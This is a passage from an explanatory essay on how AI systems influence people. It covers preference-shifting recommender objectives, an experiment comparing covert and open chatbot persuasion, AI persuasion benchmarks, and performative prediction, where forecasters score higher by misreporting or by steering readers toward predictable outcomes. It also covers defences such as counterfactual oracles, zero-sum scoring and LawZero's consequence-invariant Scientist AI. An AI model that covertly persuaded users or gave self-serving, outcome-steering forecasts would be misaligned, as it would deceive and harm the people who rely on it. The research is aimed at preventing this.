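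They compare eight objectives, each of which uses a person's possible states of mind differently. We can apply all eight to the two-day news app. A mixed reader gives the balanced feed 6 clicks and the outrage feed 5, while a hooked reader gives the balanced feed 2 and the outrage feed 10. We assume that clicks measure what each reader wants, and that the reader gets the balanced feed if the app does nothing.

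| Objective | Who judges the feeds | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The reader as she is each day | Outrage twice |
| Final reward | The reader as she is at the end | Outrage twice |
| Initial reward | The reader as she was at the start | Balanced twice |
| Natural shifts reward | The reader as she would have become without the app | Balanced twice |
| Constrained real-time reward | The reader as she is each day, but only plans that don't alter her development are allowed | Balanced twice |
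| Myopic reward | The reader as she is today, with later days ignored | Balanced twice |
| Privileged reward | Whichever reader the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible reader, each of whom must like the plan at least as much as doing nothing | Balanced twice |

Final reward is the worst of these. It scores two days of outrage at 20, because the hooked reader judges both days, and it would favor outrage even if the app ran for only one day. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

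The five objectives that protect the reader can also prevent legitimate influence. Suppose the app is for schoolchildren, with easy games in place of the balanced feed, mathematics in place of the outrage feed, and a pupil who has come to love mathematics in place of the hooked reader. The numbers stay the same but now measure enjoyment. Under the five cautious objectives, the app gives the pupil games on both days. It teaches him mathematics only under real-time reward and final reward.

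An objective that depends only on these numbers must choose the same plan in both stories, so it will get one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems desirable. Privileged reward avoids the problem only because designers can make the moral judgment themselves, favoring the mixed reader in one story and the lover of mathematics in the other.

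ParetoUD is the paper's attempt to allow some influence without judging which kinds are legitimate. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if every reachable state of mind rates it at least as highly as inaction. From these plans, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one state without making it worse for another. In the app, the mixed reader vetoes outrage because it would get 10 clicks from her over two days, while balance would get 12. The bored pupil vetoes mathematics in the same way.

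The veto works only if the person dislikes the new thing at first. If the mixed reader gave outrage 7 clicks, ParetoUD would get her hooked on outrage, as a myopic or path-specific app would. This is partly because the example uses clicks as the reward, whereas Carroll and colleagues assume the rewards are accurate. Under that assumption, their main complaint about ParetoUD is that it is too cautious. In the original Bob example, it permits only inaction.

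Their argument works against objectives that depend only on how each self would score each plan, but it leaves open whether other information could distinguish the two stories. Those scores don't record whether the person knew what was happening, whether anyone gave her good reasons or whether she wanted to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a wish to be influenced. Adding one would help someone who asks a music app to get them into jazz, but not the bored pupil, who never asked to like mathematics.

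We also can't infer from the examples how often people's possible selves conflict in practice, since the authors built them to make each objective fail. The authors are cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### Hidden and open persuasion

A large experiment from November 2026 makes it possible to compare the tests on real people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

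- One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and without arousing suspicion.
- Another used the same chatbot without these instructions.
- The rest also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

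| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

A penalty on large shifts, such as those above 5 points, would therefore apply to the open conversation but not to the hidden campaign. A test for covertness would flag only the hidden campaign, and a test for intent would flag both, because both chatbots had instructions to change people's minds.

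The hidden campaign had little effect, partly because it seldom reached anyone. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mention the topic, even after Velez and colleagues added platform features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Among people who heard the chatbot argue its side because it was instructed to, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but the effect on their views was no larger.

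A determined company might produce larger effects, because the instructions were deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the model to be more persuasive. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinion to move easily, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

Small shifts can still matter if a system reaches enough people. One point among 10 million voters would be 100,000 votes. But an effect this small is very hard to measure. In principle a randomized experiment supplies the missing baseline, because the control group shows how opinion would have developed, on average, without the hidden arguments. Yet with 2,566 people completing the final survey, the 95 percent confidence interval for the one-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. The three-question index gave slightly clearer evidence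 of an effect. A developer who wanted to train against such shifts would need an estimate like this for every policy they were considering.

Asking people about covertness worked somewhat better. Users of the stealth chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say their chatbot was trying to persuade them and felt biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Both groups answered the same questions, which reduces the worry that leading questions produced the result. But the differences were small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and a developer could not use them to identify which users had noticed anything.

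### Whether persuasion follows the evidence

Open persuasion is not necessarily legitimate, and current AI systems are very good at it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people, using nearly 19,000 text conversations.

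The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn large bonuses. The AI systems still moved people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

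The systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human-length messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

A test that only checked whether the system offered arguments would allow this, because it looks like persuasion by giving reasons. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

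These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly replace true claims with false ones. Still, the correlations suggest that people's openness to argument only weakly protects them against false arguments. An open conversation full of factual claims may therefore fail Gorin's standard if nobody has made sure that the claims are true, because people who know that the system is trying to persuade them still can't easily tell whether they should be persuaded.

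The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. A penalty on the size of a shift would therefore depend heavily on when developers measured the shift. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of their open conversation as soon as it ended. Several months later, that effect might not have been much larger than the effect of the hidden campaign.

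Some checks don't require measuring people. Hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send it the same questions over time and look for answers that become more political. Auditors could also check whether its claims are true. Neither check requires a model of how anyone's preferences would have developed, and a system can't pass either one by changing its users' minds. But auditors would find nothing wrong with any single story in the feed that keeps a prejudice from fading, because every story is true. To detect that kind of influence, they would have to look at everything the man saw and estimate what he would have come to believe without it.

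## Forecasts of people that change what people do

Designers who can't define manipulation could instead build a system that only makes predictions and leaves people to decide what to do with them. It wouldn't choose what people see in their feeds or write messages to them. If training rewards only accurate predictions, it seems to give the system no incentive to influence anyone.

Once people read a forecast, it is also a message, and the forecaster chooses its content. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it was about. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives some modern examples. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there,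 and the road fills up.

A *performative prediction* is one that changes the outcome it predicts. A forecaster that makes such predictions can improve its accuracy by understanding people better or by getting them to act in ways it can predict.

### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, gave the standard definitions. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people have responded to that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

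PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about. Comparing models on current data will therefore not reveal anything better than a stable model, although a different model might do better by changing the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

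Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Each round fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that a change in the model moves the distribution by at most ε times the size of the change. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining therefore converges if people respond weakly enough to the model.

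If people respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, as if every driver avoided a road whenever a jam seemed likely. The forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever as the model is retrained.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop ways to minimize performative risk directly. This serves whoever operates the model, but not necessarily the people it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why by comparing a new model θ with the current model φ:

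PR(θ) = Risk(θ on φ's data) + [Risk(θ on its own data) − Risk(θ on φ's data)].

They call the first term "learning" and the bracketed term "steering". A news app that uses click forecasts to choose its front page could reduce the steering term by getting its readers hooked, because hooked readers are easier to predict.

### Paying a forecaster to be honest

Forecasters who state probabilities often receive rewards set by a *scoring rule*, which gives S(p, i) for a report p when outcome i occurs. Let S(p, q) be the expected reward when the true probabilities are q. The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, so no report does better on average than the truth. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse on average.

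The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. It deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, a forecaster loses 0.21 on average by saying 30 percent and 0.25 by saying 50.

This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the weather. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) drops this assumption and lets the true probability be a function f(p) of the reported probability p. An honest report is then a *fixed point*, where f(p) = p and the prediction is still accurate after people have reacted to it. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

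In their main example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate exactly when one of the brackets is zero, so the newspaper could honestly print 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table compares these three forecasts with two other reports under the quadratic rule.

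| Forecast of a run | True chance after readers react | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This is false, because the bank survives about one time in eighteen. No other forecast makes a run more likely.

The problem extends beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, another forecast can score higher than the honest one, even when there is exactly one honest forecast. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability.

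### Why a small lie pays

A simpler bank makes the reason clearer. Suppose the true chance of a run after a report p is 0.3 + 0.25p. The honest forecast solves p = 0.3 + 0.25p, which gives 40 percent. If q is the true chance, the average penalty under the quadratic rule is q − 2pq + p². Substituting q = 0.3 + 0.25p turns this into

0.3 − 0.35p + 0.5p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.35. After a report of 35 percent, the true chance of a run is 38.75 percent.

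*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the penalty in a standard way into the squared error, (p − q)², and the variance of the outcome, q(1 − q), which is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening.

| Report | True chance | Squared error | Variance | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
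| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24000 | 0.24000 |
| 35% | 38.75% | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |

If the forecaster shifts its report slightly away from the honest one, the loss in accuracy is proportional to the square of the shift, while the gain from a more predictable outcome is proportional to the shift itself. A small enough lie therefore benefits the forecaster unless the outcome's variance is flat at that point, as it is at 50 percent.

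Here the dishonest forecast happens to help the bank. If the chance of a run were 0.45 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast probability, the honest forecast would be 60 percent, but the best-scoring forecast would be 65 percent, and publishing it would make a run slightly more likely. The scoring rule rewards moving the chance of a run away from 50 percent in whichever direction is easier.

### How dishonest the best report can be

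For the quadratic rule with n possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L ‖p − u‖,

where u gives every outcome probability 1/n and L is the most by which f can multiply a change in the report. With two outcomes, the error in the stated probability is therefore at most L times the report's distance from 50 percent. In the simpler bank example L is 0.25 and the report is 15 points from 50 percent, so the limit is 3.75 points, which is exactly the error that occurs. If L is below 1, the distance from the honest forecast is at most L/(1 − L) times the same 15 points. That comes to 5 points, which is again exact.

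The same influence can do more damage in other cases. If the chance of a run is 0.125 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast probability of a run, the best-scoring forecast is zero, even though the true chance is then one in eight.

When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can shrink these errors. For any L and any tolerance, some strictly proper rule keeps the best report within that tolerance of the truth. But under such a rule, the penalty for the same small error varies enormously. It might be huge near two-thirds and almost zero near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such tight limits has this defect, and they suspect that an AI model trained with one would forecast badly wherever the penalties were small.

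There is now a little evidence that uneven stakes hurt training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events with five different strictly proper rules. The model trained with the rule that put most of its weight on forecasts near 50 percent was the worst calibrated. Its stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by 9.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 for the model trained with the logarithmic rule. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, and none of the five rules varied its stakes as sharply as the rules that Oesterheld and colleagues need.

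With three or more outcomes, even such extreme rules fail. For any given L, no proper rule can guarantee an error below a certain size, and for weak influence that size grows at least in proportion to L. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random forms of influence over five outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. The simulated influence was random and often strong, so this figure is weak evidence about any real forecaster.

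### Accurate forecasts of a worse world

Even if a forecaster could only give honest reports, the bank would still have three possible futures, and the forecast would determine which one happened. The two-outcome rules with very small errors always favor either the lowest or the highest fixed point, so the newspaper would print about 10 or about 90 percent, depending on the rule. If it printed 90, readers could check its record for years and find it accurate, even though 10 would have been just as accurate and would have saved most of the banks.

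Better accuracy therefore doesn't remove the incentive to make people more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the extreme case, that a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one.

Accurate forecasts can also do harm when no one has an incentive to steer outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, more of them may die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because these patients never receive it.

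*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a medical model can harm a group of patients in this way and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after the hospital starts using it. It also proves that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model is useless for their decisions because it changes nothing. To be useful, a warning often has to make the outcome it predicts less likely. For example, if a school's early warning system for dropouts works, some of the pupils it flags will graduate because it flagged them.

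### Influence measured on real platforms

A forecaster's power to steer people depends on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power*, the largest average change a company could cause in its users' behavior or other data by changing its algorithm.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a lower limit on this power for search engines. Over five months, more than 80 volunteers made about 57,000 searches with a browser extension that randomly rearranged their Google and Bing results. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66 percent.

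The experiment shows that the order in which a system presents its guesses about what people want can change a large share of their choices. It doesn't show how strongly readers respond to published forecasts, because search users see ranked results, not stated probabilities.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to break the link between a forecast's influence and its reward. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

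1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random device decides whether to erase it.
2. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Even if it has an excellent model of how readers would react, it gains nothing by exploiting their reactions.

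Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because the company then made 70 percent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if a prediction of 6 was published. With training, the network's error on unpublished predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For this company, a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but a counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for giving it.

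Whether this matters depends on the question. A driver wants to know how busy the road will be after everyone has seen the traffic forecast, but a bank regulator may well prefer to know what will happen if nobody issues a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general, saying that the best predictions are those that people prevent from coming true.

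The design also limits people to questions whose answers an automatic system can check after an erasure. To check an answer about whether a medical treatment works, doctors would have to try the treatment without having read it. People also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so making them rare lets people read more answers but slows its training.

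*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar proposal for predictive models already in use, which is to keep a hold-out set of people whom the model is not allowed to influence. In medicine, for example, some patients would receive standard care whatever the model predicted. Their outcomes would provide retraining data that the model hadn't influenced, but these patients would miss any benefit from the model. In *Counterfactual Planning*, erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so everyone can read every answer. However, the answers are only as good as that model's representation of a world without them.

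Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This would make it hard for the oracle to write a persuasive message, but it wouldn't protect the bank. Even if the oracle could only answer "10 percent" or "90 percent", its choice between them would still determine whether a run was likely.

### Forecasts that depend on the reader's decision

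Forecasters can also predict what will happen under each decision the reader might make. Boeken and colleagues use the example of an epidemic. If a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, and a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, every forecast may prove false. But the forecaster can say how many cases to expect with distancing and how many without. If the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision, neither number depends on what the forecaster says:

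forecast → decision → outcome

Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how the forecast affects people, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the decision blocks every path from forecast to outcome in this way.

However, the forecaster can still influence the decision. Suppose a doctor will choose whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast recovery rate. Treatment A cures 50 percent of patients and treatment B cures 25 percent. (The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who first studied this problem in 2010.)

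| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Doctor chooses | Average penalty under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 0.19 |

The forecaster scores better by giving a false forecast for the better treatment, A, so that the doctor chooses the worse one, B, whose results are easier to predict. Its record will also look perfect, because the forecast for B was correct and nobody tests the forecast for A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and that in some cases the best-scoring forecast is wrong even about the treatment the doctor chooses.

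The doctor could sometimes choose at random and give more weight to the forecasts for rarely chosen treatments. This rewards honest forecasts, but some patients get the worse treatment, and nobody could responsibly try every option at random. Another option is to reward the forecaster according to how well patients do. That gives it a reason to recommend the better treatment, but someone must then score each patient's outcome, and a forecaster that tries to raise this score is an ordinary optimizer with a reward it might hack.

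Boeken and colleagues suggest penalizing only the error and not the variance. If n patients receive the same treatment, a share r of them recover and the forecast was p, the penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true recovery rate. Choosing a predictable treatment no longer improves the score, which removes the incentive to misreport A. But the forecaster still has no strong incentive to forecast A accurately, since it can get a perfect score by misreporting A and being right about B. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each decision, so it can't score a forecast of a single election. In the first bank example, it would give the same score to forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent.

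### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to score two or more forecasters against one another. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, outcome) − average of s(pⱼ, outcome) over the other forecasters j,

where s is an ordinary strictly proper rule. The total is always zero. A forecaster who steers the doctor towards a predictable treatment makes the task easier for its rivals too, so the advantage cancels out.

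Suppose two forecasters tell the doctor that treatment A cures only 20 percent of patients. The doctor chooses B, and both score zero. Now suppose one forecaster switches to the truth. If the doctor acts on the higher forecast for each treatment, she chooses A. The honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.25 and the liar's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09.

Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the doctor chooses the best treatment in every equilibrium, and every forecast for that treatment is honest. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. The doctor doesn't have to reveal which outcomes she prefers. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

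The assumption of shared knowledge is strong, since real forecasters have different information. Hudson leaves the theory for that case to future work. The method also needs a detailed list of decisions. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish to order. A forecaster can then predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which leads the professor to order a cheap dish and makes the prediction come true. Splitting decisions more finely reduces this influence, and Hudson shows that someone reading the forecasts can search a very long list with few comparisons.

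In small experiments, neural networks predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated user usually chose the action that seemed best. Hudson deliberately let training reward the networks for influencing the user's choice. Under the usual objective, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the user's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed much of the manipulation that networks had already learned. It worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of one network.

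### Judging forecasts as if they had no influence

The remaining approach is to hold the outcome fixed when calculating, during training, which forecast would have been best. In the simpler bank example, when the forecaster reports a 35 percent chance of a run, runs happen 38.75 percent of the time, so its next report is 38.75 percent. Runs then happen about 39.7 percent of the time, and the reports approach 40 percent. Each update treats the latest frequency as fixed, so training doesn't reward the forecaster for having changed it.

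Perdomo and colleagues studied this kind of retraining. For the quadratic rule, γ and β are both 2, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1, and here ε is 0.25. In the original bank example, ε is about 1.25 and the guarantee fails. Retraining moves a forecast of 59 percent down to 10 percent and a forecast of 61 percent up to 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the outcome depends on where training happened to begin and not on a search for the most predictable world. But depositors still lose if the forecast for their bank starts at 61 percent.

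Training on events that are already over goes further, because the forecasts can't affect those events. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. They showed the model only information available before a cutoff date and scored its forecasts against what happened later. With the quadratic rule as the reward, the model's average penalty on new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165, so this kind of training can produce a better forecaster. But the model can't learn how readers will respond to its own forecasts from events it couldn't influence, so its published forecasts may be wrong wherever readers respond strongly.

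Hudson lists several ways steering could return even if developers never train for it. A model might search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or the market might keep the forecasters that perform best in use, and those could be the ones that steer. A model trained only on the past might also behave differently when given information that people will read its answers. Consequence-invariant training, which is meant to avoid favoring any model for the effects of its outputs, would have to prevent these as well.

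## Training a predictor with no reward for consequences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed plan for consequence-invariant training. It proposes the Scientist AI, a system that would have a full model of people but no goals for what they do, as an alternative to AI agents. The paper argues that a system can predict how people and other agents will behave without having goals of its own. Such a system could help scientists and check the actions of less trusted AI agents.

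To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, the 2025 paper suggests predicting what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence. Like the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, these may be wrong once people act on them.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more exact design that can also predict the effects of its own answers. Many of them work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system. In this design, a trained predictor only estimates probabilities, and separate code decides what to do with them.

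### Recording who said what

The Scientist AI proposal would change the training data to keep the predictor from imitating the flattery and persuasion in human writing. It would record direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results as facts, and nearly everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. The proposal calls this step *contextualization*.

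Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. Suppose half of such products are safe, and companies make this claim about 99 percent of safe products and 90 percent of unsafe ones. The claim then raises the probability that the product is safe from 50 to only about 52 percent.

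The same step separates what people say they want from what they want. If a reader writes that she only cares about serious news, the dataset records that she wrote it. Her actual preference is an unobserved variable, which the predictor estimates from this and other evidence. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the records. If a record contains a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true.

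This may work less well for preferences than for physics. Nobody can measure a preference directly, so the predictor could treat "she wants local news" as meaning "people would say that she wants local news". Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because one fact about the world can explain many different records. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether answers stay consistent when the wording changes.

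Contextualization is also a large engineering task. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The design rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the predictor from scratch.

### The target of training

Training pushes the predictor towards a *Bayesian posterior*, which is what one should believe after starting with certain assumptions and taking all the evidence into account. The starting assumptions are the *prior*, P₀, which here gives more weight to simpler explanations of the world. If D is the fixed dataset, the correct answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" is

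P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The training loss is zero only if the predictor, Q, answers every question with the posterior. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, and nobody can calculate it exactly. But it depends only on the prior and the data, not on what people will do when they hear the answer.

The predictor starts as a random network, which is unlikely to have a coherent goal, and it should end up close to a posterior that has no goal. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) identifies the difficulty as keeping the predictor from acquiring a goal during training.

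### What the training rule forbids

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and must also predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and losing on purpose. Consequence-invariant training is meant to give a predictor no reason to make its predictions come true. No part of training may favor a predictor for what its published answers cause, or for what anyone expects or hopes they will cause.

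Applied to a program that forecasts what the news app's readers will do, the rule works as follows:

| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Reward forecasts that lead readers to click more | No |
| Reward forecasts that lead readers to make better choices | No |
| Keep the saved version whose published forecasts had the smallest errors | No |
| Choose a version by its errors on the fixed dataset | Yes |
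| Train it to say what would happen if the app published a certain forecast | Yes |
| Add what happened after publication to a new dataset, for a later training run | Yes |

The rule forbids rewards even for good consequences, because any such reward would teach the predictor to choose its answers for their effects.

The ban on choosing versions by their published record also matters. In the previous section's bank example, developers who chose this way would prefer a version that falsely announced that a run was certain over one that published the honest estimate of a 10 percent chance.

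The predictor is allowed to predict consequences because it can be trained to do so without being rewarded for causing them. It can estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper prints a forecast of 10 percent, the chance if it prints 60, and so on. Each of these questions has its own answer, and training does not reward the predictor for which forecast the newspaper prints. However, the newspaper will print at most one of these forecasts, so there will be no data on what would have happened under the others. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

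### The formal definition

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Let σ be a way of rearranging possible worlds that leaves the past alone and doesn't change how probable anything is under the prior. Write σx and σy for the statements that x and y turn into. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In other words, it can't favor one of two futures if the prior treats them alike.

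In an example adapted from the paper, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor forecasts a chance between 25 and 75 percent that the number will rise, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could forecast 75 percent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above 10. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would stay near 10. The definition rules this out because swapping up and down turns 10 into −10, and the predictor must treat the two alike. If it forecasts 75 percent at −5, it must forecast 25 percent at 5, but holding the number near 10 requires 75 percent at both.

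But a predictor that holds the number near 0 passes the test, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. A predictor that answers 50 percent to every question also passes. The protection depends on how many suitable rearrangements exist and how many of them the predictor's questions can express, which the paper doesn't analyze. This matters for influence on people, because a reader who gets hooked on outrage is not a mirror image of one who stays mixed. The definition may therefore be of little use for judging a predictor that favors one of these outcomes.

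A random network will make lopsided errors at first, so the design requires only training, not the initial predictor, to be consequence-invariant. The loss must not change when σ rearranges the predictor, and a training step from one predictor to another must be as likely as the step between their rearranged versions. The paper argues informally that rewarding particular outcomes would break this condition, but leaves the exact relationship between the condition and the plain-language rule to future work.

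### Choosing what to publish

The code around the predictor, which the designers call the scaffold, controls whether an answer is released. It first uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then converts each probability p to *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

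The scaffold also has to choose when several forecasts would each come true if made, such as 10, 60 and 90 percent in the bank example. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the least committal forecast. That would probably be 60 percent, and 60 percent of the banks would then suffer runs. In the later paper, the scaffold can prefer the forecast with the lowest risk of harm, which is 10 percent.

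This is much better for depositors, but it is also optimization, because the scaffold uses a model of people's reactions to choose the message with the best effect. The designers accept this as long as the scaffold follows explicit rules that people can audit. So the Scientist AI keeps its human model out of optimization during training, but not when it is in use.

Checking answers one at a time can also miss gradual influence. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, they total 5, which would raise a 0.1 percent risk to about 13 percent. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and assume that the whole series of answers would be safe if the predictor matched the posterior.

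### The safety bound

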